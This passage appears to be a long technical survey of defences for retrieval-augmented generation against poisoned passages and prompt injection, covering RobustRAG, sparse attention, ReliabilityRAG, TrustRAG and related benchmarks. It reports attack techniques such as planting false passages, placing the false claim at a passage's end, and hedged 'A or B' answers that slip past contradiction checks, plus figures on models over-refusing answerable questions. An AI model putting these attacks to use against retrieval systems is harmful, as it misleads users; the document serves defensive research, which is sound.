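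A second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each reply endorsed the attacker's answer or only mentioned it. It agreed with human reviewers on 64 of the 69 replies that both labelled definitively. With only 100 questions per dataset, the 13-point rise on Natural Questions could be partly chance, but the 26-point rise on HotpotQA is hard to explain that way. Counting all replies that contained the attacker's answer gave smaller rises, from 60 to 72 on HotpotQA and from 64 to 70 on Natural Questions, and the uncertainty range for the Natural Questions rise includes zero.

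The cause isn't established, but one possibility, based on the counts, is that the planted passage looked like the most reliable evidence available. A PoisonedRAG text states its answer outright, while the correct answer in HotpotQA often depends on two passages. Only 21 of the 100 attacked HotpotQA sets still had all the honest passages needed to answer. A model trying to ignore weak evidence might discard the incomplete honest evidence and keep the planted passage.

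The other possibility is that the warning made the model more decisive. Without it, 60 HotpotQA replies contained the attacker's answer but only 35 endorsed it, so about 25 named the answer without clearly accepting it. With the warning, that gap shrank to about 11. The model may have started picking the better-supported answer where it had previously discussed both, which would raise endorsements even though the evidence hadn't changed. Both explanations are guesses, and a designer who sees the same effect should read the replies that changed.

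The result comes from one small model and one version of the warning. It does not show that warnings always backfire, since Setiawan cites earlier experiments in which sceptical prompts helped more capable models resist PoisonedRAG. The warning also differs from the instruction in GRAB-RAG, which gave the model a definite condition for refusing and reduced answers based on false passages. Still, a warning can backfire, so it should be tested before use.

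### Which source to believe

A prompt can also specify what the model should do when the passages conflict with its memory. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two such policies on fifteen systems. The strict policy requires the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they appear mistaken. The soft policy has the model prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflict with well-known facts.

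The experiment used questions that a model had answered correctly without being given any documents. One statement in the evidence passage was then edited to support a false answer, and the experiment measured how often the model switched to that answer. The edited statement appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the passage. The table shows the average over these three positions for questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset.

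| System | Switched to the false answer, strict policy | Switched, soft policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 10.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 22.3% | 7.5% |
| Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (average) | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four search agents trained by reinforcement learning (average) | 48.0% | 37.6% |

The strict policy did worse than the soft one for every system, including on medical exam questions, where GPT-5.6 switched 21.4% of the time in English under the strict policy and 9.8% under the soft one. Telling a model to "answer only from the documents" is a common way to stop it from making things up, and all the single-prompt policies in GRAB-RAG included this instruction. It may reduce invented answers, but it also makes the model defer more to a planted passage.

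In a separate test with two models of about 8 billion parameters, Zhou and colleagues found no clear sign that the soft policy stopped the models from learning new facts from good passages. On questions the models had got wrong closed-book, genuine evidence led to the correct answer 70% to 73% of the time under either policy. However, the soft policy could lead a model to defend an outdated answer when a fact has changed since training, and a trivia test provides little evidence about that risk.

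The soft policy moves the closed-book check into the prompt, so it too can protect only answers that the model already knows. Zhou and colleagues count switches only among questions with such answers, so the low rates in the table don't apply to questions about a newly invented supplement or a company's internal files. They also required a single answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have refused or hedged if allowed to.

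Under the strict policy, models also switched more often when the false statement came at the end of the passage (37.0% of the time on average) than when it was in the middle (30.3%). A smaller check with paired questions found the same pattern. An attacker who writes the whole passage can put the false statement at the end.

### Newer models and training

Larger models don't necessarily refuse when they should. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on answerable questions after altering either the question or the passages. The alterations included contradictions, missing facts, ambiguity and false assumptions in the question. Some were mild enough that the model should still answer. For the rest, the model had to refuse and give the right reason.

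Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal score on single-passage questions, at 73.0%. On questions with several documents, it scored 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. These scores need careful reading because a model gets no credit for refusing for the wrong reason, and models often gave missing information as the reason when the problem was something else. For a user who just needs the system not to answer, that is a much smaller mistake than a wrong answer, but it matters if the system has to choose between refusing and explaining a conflict.

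GPT-4o had the opposite problem. On the single-passage questions, it missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made but refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Models that missed fewer refusals tended to make more false ones. Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) for reasoning raised its refusal score by less than one percentage point, which matches the small benefit of reasoning in GRAB-RAG.

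None of these studies measured how often a 2026 frontier model refuses when its only relevant passage is false. RAG-Stress shows that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 give up correct answers less often than small models, though still in roughly one case in six to one in five under the strict policy, but it doesn't test refusal. RefusalBench does, but on models from 2025 and earlier, and GRAB-RAG covers only small models. Kalai and colleagues found that several newer models refuse more when the prompt states a penalty for errors, but their questions came without passages.

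Training can change how often a model refuses. Muhamed and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 2, an open model, trained in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example replies, and direct preference optimization teaches it to favour the better of two replies. The preference-trained versions had higher refusal scores at every size, and at 7 billion parameters the score was 3.4 times as high. But even the largest preference-trained version, with 32 billion parameters, scored only 19.3%.

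A model that refuses more often doesn't always have better judgement. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model using labels for whether the context was sufficient. This could make the model refuse more often, but it also gave fewer correct answers. They had more success leaving the main model unchanged and training a small separate model to decide when the main model should answer, based on the main model's confidence and a sufficiency label. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

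Training a model to search may even make it more likely to accept false answers. The search agents in RAG-Stress switched to the false answer most often, even under the soft policy, though they differ from the other systems in too many ways to attribute this to training alone. Training for refusal should include fluent false passages, since a model trained only on examples with missing evidence can learn to detect gaps very well and still accept a planted answer.

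## Reading passages separately and combining the answers

A system can have the model answer from each passage alone, instead of putting all the passages in one prompt, and then use a program to combine the answers. A planted passage then controls only the answer from that passage. Xiang and colleagues call this approach isolate-then-aggregate and use it in RobustRAG, which they can prove resists planted passages on some questions.

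Reading passages separately also suits the refusal instruction. In GRAB-RAG, small models with that instruction almost always refused when the evidence was missing. A model that sees only a passage on the right subject without the answer is in the same situation, so it should reply "I don't know", and that passage is not counted. A planted passage still produces the attacker's answer, but it counts only once, however well written it is.

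### Counting votes

Voting is easiest when the possible answers are fixed in advance, as in a multiple-choice test. The answer from each passage read separately counts as one vote. The vote margin is the leading answer's vote count minus the runner-up's.

In the earlier example, six passages gave answer A and two gave B, a margin of 4. Suppose the attacker controls up to three of the eight. At worst, all three are among A's six votes, and without them A still leads three to two. With four planted passages, the honest vote could be tied at two each. In general, if the observed vote margin is larger than k', the leading answer also leads among the honest passages in the set.

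That doesn't cover honest passages that the attack pushed off the list. If two of A's six votes come from planted passages, the two honest passages they displaced might both have supported B, in which case the original search would have produced a tie at four each. To be sure the attack hasn't changed the winner of the original search, the designer needs a margin larger than 2k'.

A stable vote can still be wrong. At k' = 3, the six-to-two vote passes the margin test, although hedging is already the better choice under the cost rule at k' = 2. The margin test rules out only one source of error, so the system still needs the cost rule to decide whether to answer.

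Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), grouping the answers from separate passages by similarity before voting cut attack success from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten. But this risks grouping different answers that vary by only one digit, such as 1987 and 1988.

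### Counting keywords

RobustRAG's keyword aggregation counts words instead of whole answers. The model first answers the question from each passage alone, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if it finds no relevant information. The program discards replies that contain this phrase, leaving n replies.

From each remaining reply, the program extracts the informative words, such as names, nouns, numbers and adjectives, along with phrases made of several such words in a row. Each keyword counts only once per reply, so repeating "Fuji" forty times in a passage gains the attacker nothing. The program keeps every keyword whose count is at least

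min(αn, β),

where α is a fraction of the replies and β is a fixed cap. Finally, the model answers the question again from the surviving keywords, listed in alphabetical order. It doesn't see the passages this time, so an attacker can influence the last prompt only through the choice of keywords.

Xiang and colleagues used α = 0.2 and β = 3 for short answers. The table shows what happens to a false keyword that appears only in planted passages, with α = 0.3 for comparison. The count n includes the replies from planted passages.

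| Replies other than "I don't know" (n) | Threshold, α = 0.2 | False keyword from one planted passage | From two | Threshold, α = 0.3 | From one | From two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | Dropped | Kept | 3.0 | Dropped | Dropped |
| 8 | 1.6 | Dropped | Kept | 2.4 | Dropped | Dropped |
| 6 | 1.2 | Dropped | Kept | 1.8 | Dropped | Kept |
| 5 | 1.0 | Kept | Kept | 1.5 | Dropped | Kept |
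| 3 | 0.6 | Kept | Kept | 0.9 | Kept | Kept |

At α = 0.2, the filter removes a lone planted keyword when eight passages give answers but keeps it when five or fewer do. A system that keeps only five passages can therefore never filter it out. When k is 10, a false answer given by two planted passages always passes the filter. The cap β = 3 makes no difference in these cases, because 0.2n doesn't reach 3 until 15 passages give answers.

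Raising α removes more false keywords but also more true ones. If only two of eight replies contain the right answer, the program keeps it at α = 0.2 and drops it at α = 0.3.

A false keyword that passes the threshold may still not appear in the final answer, because the model chooses among the remaining keywords in the last step. But the model isn't given the counts. If six replies support A and two support B, both answers pass the threshold of 1.6 and appear in the same alphabetical list, which RobustRAG's prompt describes as suggestions "provided by experts". A designer who wants the system to hedge when the vote is close should have the program store the counts and apply the cost rule to them separately.

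### Adding up next-word probabilities

RobustRAG can also combine the passages while the model is writing, a method called decoding aggregation. At each step, the model uses each passage separately to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and RobustRAG adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. It leaves out a passage if the model, given only that passage, is at least 99% likely to reply "I don't know".

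Suppose eight passages remain, and the probabilities for "Everest" add up to 5.6 and those for "Fuji" to 1.9, a gap of 3.7. If the gap is larger than a threshold η, the program writes the token with the highest total. Otherwise it writes the token that the model would choose without any passages. The program then appends the chosen token to every copy of the prompt and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

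With η = 0, the setting for short answers, the program writes "Everest". For biographies, Xiang and colleagues tried η = 1, which favours quality when there is no attack, and η = 4, which favours robustness. At η = 4, even the gap of 3.7 is too small, so the program falls back on the model's memory.

An attacker can't alter the model's memory by planting passages, but that memory may not contain the answer. Without retrieval, Mistral 7B correctly answered 30% of Natural Questions items but only 8% of those from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news. The fallback works better when the model writes long texts, because grammar and the preceding words determine many of the tokens. For example, the model can usually write "in" after "was born" without a passage.

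Decoding aggregation also requires access to the model's next-token probabilities at every step. Xiang and colleagues left it out of their tests on GPT-3.5 because they could get only one next-token prediction per request, so it would have taken too many requests. Keyword aggregation needs only the text of the replies, so it works with any model.

### What a certificate proves

To cover attacks that nobody has designed yet, Xiang and colleagues work out every reply that an attacker could cause for each question. They start from the known right answer and search results without planted passages. Planted passages displace only the lowest-ranked ones, so if an attacker plants k' of the k retrieved passages, the top k − k' honest passages remain. A question is certified if every possible reply is right, and certified accuracy is the share of test questions that are certified.

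For voting, suppose k is 10, k' is 1, and the nine remaining honest passages give five votes for A and three for B. The attacker can raise B only to four, so A still wins, and the question passes if A is the right answer. If the nine split five to four, the attacker can force a tie, and the question fails.

In keyword aggregation, suppose eight of the nine honest passages and the planted one give answers. That gives n = 9, and with α = 0.2 the threshold is 1.8. A keyword that appears in two or more honest replies is kept whatever the attacker does. A keyword in only one honest reply is kept only if the planted reply repeats it, so the attacker controls whether it is kept. A keyword in no honest reply has a count of at most 1, so it is always dropped.

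The procedure runs the last prompt with the keywords that always stay plus every possible subset of the keywords the attacker controls, and takes the worst reply. It also covers the case in which the planted passage produces "I don't know", which changes n and the threshold. Fifteen attacker-controlled keywords make 32,768 combinations. If there are more than 15, the procedure stops and counts the question as a failure.

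If few passages give answers, the threshold can fall to k' or lower. The attacker can then insert any word, and no finite list covers the possible prompts. The published pseudocode builds its combinations only from words in the honest replies, so a reimplementation should add a check that fails the question in this case.

The proof for decoding aggregation relies on no probability exceeding 1. One planted passage can therefore change the gap between two tokens by at most 1, and k' planted passages by at most k'. If the gap among the clean passages is larger than η + k', it stays above η whatever the planted passages contain, so they cannot change the leading token.

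Suppose k' = 1. With η = 0, the gap has to be larger than 1. Otherwise, the attacker might be able to choose the token, and the certificate fails. With η = 1, the token is safe if the gap is larger than 2. Otherwise, the attacker can only switch the system between the leading token and the fallback. With η = 4, a gap of 3 or less always leads to the fallback, so the attacker has no influence over that token.

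Each time two tokens are possible, the reply splits into two branches, and the procedure has to follow both. Some questions produced more than 1,000 possible replies, so for some of the biographies Xiang and colleagues scored a random sample of 100 replies and took the lowest score. Those scores are estimates rather than guarantees, because the sample may have missed the worst reply.

Certification evaluates a system on test questions. A certified accuracy of 70% means that the system would answer 70% of those questions correctly under any attack within the stated limit. Replies to users can't be certified, because in live use the right answer isn't available and the search results may already be poisoned. The 70% figure isn't the chance that a particular live reply is right, and it doesn't show whether an attacker was able to change that reply.

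With the five-to-three vote, the question passes for k' = 1 during evaluation. If an attacker then adds a vote for B, the live count is five to four. The margin of one doesn't exceed k', so the live test fails even though the leading answer is correct. From the counts alone, the system can't distinguish this case from an honest four-to-four tie to which an attacker added one vote for A.

Other methods described as provably robust may not certify accuracy. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) turns every combination of a few passages into a vector and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the vectors. Ten passages make 45 pairs. If two passages are planted, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority, but if three are planted, only 21 are clean. The method gives the model an average of the passages at the centre of the cluster, and the proof limits how far an attack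 can move that centre. A small movement could still change the answer, because passages that differ only in a name or year can have very similar vectors. The guarantee is therefore weaker than certified accuracy for someone who needs to know whether the reply will be right.

### Results on older models

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, which are small or old by current standards. They used Google results for 100 questions per question-answering dataset, with ten passages and one planted passage. Certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on short-answer questions. Ordinary RAG had no certified accuracy, because there is no limit on how much one planted passage in a shared prompt can affect the answer.

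The table gives the results for Llama 2. The multiple-choice questions also come from RealtimeQA, and the researchers did not attack that version.

| Questions and method | Ordinary RAG accuracy, no attack | RobustRAG accuracy, no attack | RobustRAG accuracy under PoisonedRAG | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, voting | 79% | 78% | – | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, keywords | 61% | 64% | 64% | 34% |
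| RealtimeQA, decoding | 61% | 61% | 60% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 57% | 56% | 55% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, decoding | 57% | 53% | 51% | 36% |

On RealtimeQA with keywords, accuracy under the worst attack is between 34%, which is guaranteed for these questions, and 64%, which reflects only the attacks the researchers tried. The gap may come partly from better attacks that nobody has tried and partly from a proven bound that is lower than it needs to be. Because there are only 100 questions, these figures could also change by about nine points either way on a new sample.

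Llama 2 lost little accuracy when there was no attack, but on RealtimeQA, GPT-3.5 fell from 65.4% to 56.4% with keywords and Mistral lost seven points with decoding.

RobustRAG kept the success rate of PoisonedRAG and a prompt-injection attack to 15% or less in every test. Ordinary RAG with the two 7-billion-parameter models had rates of 37% to 97% on short-answer questions. The attacks that still worked may have been on questions that few unpoisoned passages answered, since a lone false keyword can survive there. The researchers also strengthened the attacks by repeating the malicious text ten times in the planted passage, which helps when all the passages share a prompt but doesn't affect a count of unique keywords.

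On one graphics card, RobustRAG with Mistral took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long per question as ordinary RAG when reading ten passages separately. Each call handles one passage, which is quicker than processing all ten together, and the calls can run in parallel. Much of the extra work came from repeating the same worked examples in every prompt, so a system that stores and reuses the shared part should be faster.

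### More passages, larger groups and altered pages

Increasing k, the number of retrieved passages, raised both accuracy and certified accuracy, though the gain was smaller beyond ten passages because lower-ranked results add less. Planting more passages lowered both. On the multiple-choice questions, certified accuracy was still above 50% with three planted passages out of ten but fell to zero with five.

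A designer can also let the model read small groups of neighbouring passages together, so that each isolated answer draws on more information. With groups of three, Mistral regained the seven points it had lost on RealtimeQA under decoding aggregation. But certified accuracy fell as the groups grew. Ten passages make only four groups of up to three, so one planted passage spoils a quarter of the votes, and an attacker with two can place them in different groups and control half. Putting all ten passages in one group would be the same as ordinary RAG.

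The headline figures assume an attacker who adds a page. If the attacker can instead alter an existing page, the proof must also cover the loss of each honest passage in turn. For Mistral, allowing one altered passage lowered certified accuracy on multiple choice from 71% to 59%. With keyword aggregation, it fell from 38% to 28% on RealtimeQA and from 26% to 20% on Natural Questions. With decoding aggregation, it fell further on Natural Questions, from 29% to 13%. The generator runs the same way in both cases, so a designer who expects attackers to edit existing pages, as on a wiki, can keep the same system, but the lower figures apply.

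### Questions that no single passage answers

Isolating passages works poorly for multi-hop questions, which need facts from more than one passage. Suppose the question is where the director of a certain film was born. One passage names the director, and another gives that person's birthplace without mentioning the film. Neither is enough alone, so a careful model should reply "I don't know" to both. If a planted passage states a false birthplace outright, it supplies the only answer. In keyword aggregation, n is then 1 and the threshold is 0.2, so the method keeps the false answer.

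Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage could answer. They suggest splitting a multi-hop question into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each, here finding the director first and then the birthplace. *DeFT-RAG* (2026), which presents a method for splitting questions, gives another reason to do so. A single ordinary search found all the necessary passages for only 7% of three-fact questions from the MuSiQue dataset.

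However, splitting the question into steps gives an attacker more places to interfere. A false answer at one step misdirects the later searches. If each of three steps is right 85% of the time, independently of the others, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time. The attacker can also target the step with the fewest genuine sources. The vote margin at the last step is therefore not enough, and the designer also needs to account for uncertainty from the earlier steps.

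### Long answers and scarce evidence

Long replies lose detail in the keyword step. In the biography test, a model graded each reply out of 100. Mistral's average fell from 78.4 with ordinary RAG to 64.8 with keywords, not much better than the 59.4 it got without retrieval. Decoding aggregation scored 71.2 at η = 1 but only 63.4 at η = 4, where more of the text came from the model's memory.

The certified scores for biographies range from 38.8 to 51.2 with the two open models. They are lower limits on this grade, except for the sampled scores, which are estimates. They don't show that about half the statements in a biography are true under attack. A biography whose only error is the birth date might get a good grade, but it would still mislead someone who needs that date. For a long answer, it may be safer to check each important claim as a separate short question.

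Isolation also can't make up for evidence that the search didn't find. If one honest passage answers the question, eight lack the answer and one is planted, the vote is at best a one-to-one tie. In a data void, where no honest passage answers the question, an ordinary majority rule would accept a single planted vote. The margin test prevents this because a margin of 1 doesn't exceed k' = 1, but it also rejects a correct answer that appears on only one good page. At k' = 1, an answer needs at least two passages that agree on it, and two are enough only if no passage supports a different answer.

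Recent attacks are harder to stop than the ones in the original tests. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (October 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report that their single-document attack still succeeded on 20% to 43% of targets under a RobustRAG-style defence.

Reading passages separately also leaves a security risk that answer counts don't show. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) points out that RobustRAG still lets a model read the raw planted text in each isolated call. This does little harm if the call can only return an answer. If the model can also send messages or open files, an injected instruction might make it do so before any vote takes place. *Cordon-MAS* converts the text into structured claims before any agent can act on it. A simpler precaution is to give the isolated calls no tools.

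### Isolation within one pass

*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) separates the passages inside the model instead of calling the model once for each. A language model uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens into its representation of each token. Normally, tokens in the fifth passage can draw on the first four passages. Sparse document attention blocks these connections, so tokens in a passage can draw only on the instructions and earlier tokens in the same passage. The question and the reply come after the passages, and their tokens can still draw on everything before them.

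This requires changing the attention mask, the table that determines which tokens can use which others. The model needs no retraining and writes a single reply, so there are no separate answers to combine. But the designer must be able to edit the mask, which rules out models available only through an outside company's interface.

Dekel and colleagues tested 1,000 questions per dataset. They planted passages generated by the PoisonedRAG method and made sure these were in the retrieved set. The table shows the results for Llama 8B on Natural Questions.

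| Planted passages | Accuracy, ordinary attention | Accuracy, sparse attention | Attack success, ordinary attention | Attack success, sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 33% | 37% | 41% | 17% |
| 1 of 10 | 35% | 37% | 36% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 25% | 23% | 52% | 39% |
| 2 of 10 | 27% | 28% | 47% | 24% |
| 3 of 10 | 20% | 20% | 55% | 43% |

Sparse attention always lowered the attack success rate, but accuracy barely improved in most cases. With one planted passage out of five, attack success fell by 24 points and accuracy rose by only 4. Many replies must have changed from the attacker's answer to another wrong answer or to no usable answer. Accuracy rose more on TriviaQA, from 54% to 69% with one planted passage out of five. On Natural Questions, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama showed the same pattern as the small one. Its attack success rate fell from 39% to 18%, and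 its accuracy rose from 42% to 44%.

It isn't clear why sparse attention works. Dekel and colleagues argue that ordinary attention lets planted text distort how the model represents honest passages, and they found that these representations led to the right answer less often than under sparse attention. But in the main tests with one planted passage, that passage came last, so it couldn't have distorted the honest ones, because tokens can't draw on later text. Sparse attention still more than halved attack success in that position on Natural Questions. Perhaps ordinary attention makes a planted passage more persuasive by letting the model draw on the earlier honest passages when representing it.

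Sparse attention isolates passages less strictly than RobustRAG does. The reply still draws on all the passages at once, and no vote or sum limits how much weight a planted one receives, so a designer can't calculate a certified accuracy from the number of planted passages. Dekel and colleagues tested attackers who rewrote their text after seeing the honest passages or the system's reply, and sparse attention still did better than ordinary attention. This is useful evidence, but only about the attacks they tried. They did not compare the method with RobustRAG.

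Sparse attention has an advantage on multi-hop questions because the model can combine facts from several passages. When Dekel and colleagues gave the models only the passages needed to answer HotpotQA questions, accuracy was 71% to 75% with sparse attention and 78% to 79% with ordinary attention. Brief training on 1,000 examples recovered the loss, raising sparse-attention accuracy to 92% for Llama, 79% for Qwen and 80% for Mistral. Llama's large gain may come from practice on HotpotQA rather than from sparse attention, because the comparison has no ordinary-attention model with the same training.

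## Choosing a consistent set of passages and weighing the sources

RobustRAG's votes and keyword counts limit the influence of a planted passage, but they discard most of the text. A designer can instead have the model answer from each passage separately and use those answers only to decide which passages to keep. The model then replies from the full text of those passages. This preserves more detail, but a planted passage that gets through shares a prompt with the others, and no vote limits its influence there.

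### The largest set without contradictions

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) chooses the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. The language model first answers from each passage alone, and the program drops any passage that produces "I don't know". An NLI model then compares every pair of remaining answers, and the program links two passages if the probability of a contradiction is above 0.5. In this contradiction graph, the program looks for the largest set of passages with no links between them. If several sets are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked passages. The language model then answers the question from that set.

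In the earlier case of six passages for A and two for B, every A-passage contradicts every B-passage, so the program keeps the six A-passages. If the NLI model is perfect and the honest passages all agree and are in the majority, the method keeps exactly the honest passages.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the method with five passages, two of them planted. The largest consistent sets are passages 1, 2 and 3 and passages 1, 2 and 5, and the program breaks the tie by rank, choosing 1, 2 and 3. For these to be the largest sets, passage 3 must contradict passage 5, and passage 4 must contradict passage 1 or 2. If passages 4 and 5 are the planted ones, passage 5 should have contradicted all three honest passages, but the NLI model detected only one of the contradictions. Rank settled the tie correctly here, but if the attacker had moved the same planted text up to third place and the honest passage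 down to fifth, the program would have kept the planted text.

### Sampling from a longer list

Checking every possible set takes milliseconds for up to 20 passages, but the number of sets doubles with each extra passage. For 50 passages, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random pairs, have the model answer from each pair, and look for the largest consistent set of pairs. Each passage is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it. The top passage has about a 10% chance in each draw, while the fiftieth has about a 2% chance of appearing at least once in the 40 draws.

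The method has its own guarantee. If planted passages hold 10% of the total weight, a pair is clean (contains no planted passage) with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and at least half of the 20 pairs are clean with probability at least 97.9%. A single planted passage at rank 1 holds almost exactly 10% of the weight. Yet when Shen and colleagues put one there in tests with Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA, it was in the final selection for 61.4% of questions. Accuracy was 55.2%, compared with 71.8% when the planted passage was at rank 50.

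The calculation treats all the honest passages as useful, but on average only 26% of the RealtimeQA passages contained the right answer word for word. When the program drops the unhelpful passages, the planted one makes up a larger share of what remains. The 61.4% does overstate the harm somewhat, because a pair with one good and one planted passage can still produce the right answer and stay in the selection.

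### What the theorem requires

The main theorem in *ReliabilityRAG* covers the version that checks every set. It gives conditions under which the chosen set probably contains no planted passage, with a failure probability that shrinks as k grows. At most one fifth of the passages may be planted. With m honest passages, the NLI model's error rate must be below

μ/m

when it compares two honest answers, and below

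((1 − μ)m − 1)/((1 + δ)em)

when it compares an honest answer with a planted one. Here e is about 2.718, μ is a constant below 0.5, and δ is a small positive constant. The proof adds up two ways of failing. In one, false contradictions break up the honest passages. In the other, missed contradictions let a planted passage join them.

The table applies these formulas with μ = 0.4, δ close to zero and one fifth of the passages planted. The failure column includes only false contradictions among honest passages, so the proof's total bound is higher.

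| Passages (k) | Allowed error, two honest answers | Allowed error, honest against planted | Failure probability the proof allows | Sets to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0% | 17% | 63% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2.5% | 20% | 37% | About 1 million |
| 60 | 0.8% | 21% | 4% | About 10^18 |

With ten passages, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. By 60 passages, this part of the bound is useful, but the NLI model has to be almost perfect on honest answers, and there are far too many sets to check.

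The 63% bound is loose, though. With ten passages and independent errors at the 5% limit, the chance of that many false contradictions is about 5% by direct calculation. Shen and colleagues also simulated graphs with an error rate of 5% for pairs of honest answers and 20% or 40% for pairs of one honest and one planted answer. Planted passages almost never got into the largest set until they made up about three of ten passages, or seven of twenty.

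Real NLI models may not meet the limits. The model used in these experiments is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a test designed to fool such models. Those error rates, about 9% and 30%, are well above the 5% and 17% allowed at k = 10. They may not carry over, though, because the tests use three labels and longer sentences, and mistaking "entails" for "neutral" does no harm here. The designer should measure the error on pairs of short answers from the actual system.

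A bigger problem is that both the proof and the simulations assume independent errors. If an NLI model has an independent 40% chance of missing each contradiction, it misses all eight between one planted answer and eight honest ones less than 0.1% of the time. But if all eight honest answers are "Everest", the model is making the same comparison eight times, so if the planted answer's wording makes it miss one contradiction, it will probably miss them all.

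Shen and colleagues tried an attack of this kind, in which the planted passage makes the model answer "A or B", where A is correct. NLI models rarely treat this as contradicting "A". When the planted passage ranked first among 50, the attack raised its chance of selection from 61.4% to 72.4%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose A when it read the selected passages together. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one adaptive attack, which required the attacker to name the right answer.

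### Results with one planted passage

Shen and colleagues compared their method with RobustRAG's keyword version and two methods that rely more on the model's judgement. AstuteRAG has the model write down what it already knows, combine this with the passages and choose the most reliable answer. InstructRAG, in this comparison, uses examples in the prompt to teach the model to explain which passages are useful before answering.

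The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages. Each cell shows the scores with no attack, with a prompt injection in the top-ranked passage, and with one in the tenth passage. A model graded the biographies out of 100.

| Method | RealtimeQA accuracy | Natural Questions accuracy | Biography score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77 / 49 / 64 | 67 / 31 / 41 | 81 / 66 / 10 |
| AstuteRAG | 60 / 45 / 61 | 59 / 58 / 55 | 59 / 54 / 64 |
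| InstructRAG | 68 / 56 / 52 | 55 / 49 / 39 | 62 / 38 / 63 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71 / 68 / 70 | 60 / 58 / 59 | 61 / 60 / 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 / 70 / 76 | 66 / 60 / 65 | 80 / 78 / 79 |

ReliabilityRAG performed almost as well as undefended RAG when there was no attack. It did far better than RobustRAG on biographies, where RobustRAG's keywords lose too much detail. On the two question sets, it led RobustRAG by only about two points when the planted passage came first. AstuteRAG and InstructRAG were much weaker with a small model. On RealtimeQA, an injection in the top passage cut Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 66% to 3% with AstuteRAG and to 7% with InstructRAG.

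When the researchers planted false facts instead of instructions, AstuteRAG scored highest in one comparison. With GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA and the planted passage ranked first, it scored 66.4%, while RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both scored 60.4%. This makes sense because a model is likely to have learned the answers to trivia questions in training.

It is less clear how much of ReliabilityRAG's success comes from detecting contradictions. In another test, Shen and colleagues reversed each NLI result with a probability of 50%, which made every link in the graph random. With an injection in the tenth passage, Mistral still answered 51% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 66% when 10% of the results were reversed and 12% with ordinary RAG. Most of the gain at that rank therefore remained without any useful information about contradictions. It may come from the program's other steps,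 which discard passages with no answer, shorten the prompt and prefer higher ranks. A designer should test those simpler steps on their own before adding an NLI model.

### Clusters in place of contradictions

*TrustRAG* (2025) converts passages into vectors and uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to find groups of suspiciously similar passages that may have been planted. The model then compares the remaining passages with its own knowledge and resolves any conflicts. Clustering can detect an attack that plants five variations on one text. But Shen and colleagues object that planted texts needn't form a separate cluster, because an attacker can make them resemble legitimate ones.

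TrustRAG's own tests suggest that it needs both clustering and conflict resolution. Without conflict resolution, attack success was 2% to 19% in four of the five attack conditions on each dataset but 47% to 50% in the remaining one. The higher rates would make sense if that condition used a single planted passage, which would have no other planted passages to cluster with. Without clustering, attack success ranged from 11% to 57%. Conflict resolution, like the closed-book checks in GRAB-RAG, helps only when the model's training covered something relevant to the question.

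PRA-RAG avoids relying on the model's memory by looking for the centre of a majority of passage combinations. Its guarantee depends on the size of those combinations. With two planted passages among ten, most pairs are clean but fewer than half of the groups of three are (56 of 120), so the guarantee works only for single passages and pairs at that level of poisoning.

Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy and 1% attack success on MS MARCO, a set of real search queries, with 20% of the passages planted. Their proof is harder to rely on. It bounds the movement of the centre at three times an estimated radius, so a loose cluster gives a loose bound. They also say that the method needs no clear separation between clean and planted passages, but later use such a separation to argue that the centre stays among the clean ones. The method's last step also gives more weight to passages that resemble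 the question, a quality that attackers already try to maximize.

### Consistency in long answers

Two biographies can agree on a person's career but disagree on the birth date, so keeping or dropping whole passages is a crude choice for long answers. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats each sentence as a separate claim. It uses an NLI model to compare claims from different passages that share enough words, then searches again for evidence against the leading claims. It scores each claim mainly by how many others support it, with smaller bonuses for a reputable domain and a good retrieval score. It then removes claims one at a time, as long as each removal makes the remaining set more consistent.

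Before the model answers, the program checks whether the surviving claims contradict each other rarely enough and come from enough different web domains. If so, the model writes from the claims alone. Otherwise it ignores the search results and gives a closed-book answer. Eletter and colleagues tested this check by having another model rewrite retrieved passages to include errors. They found that 87.2% of questions passed with clean passages, 48.6% when half the passages were false, and none when all of them were.

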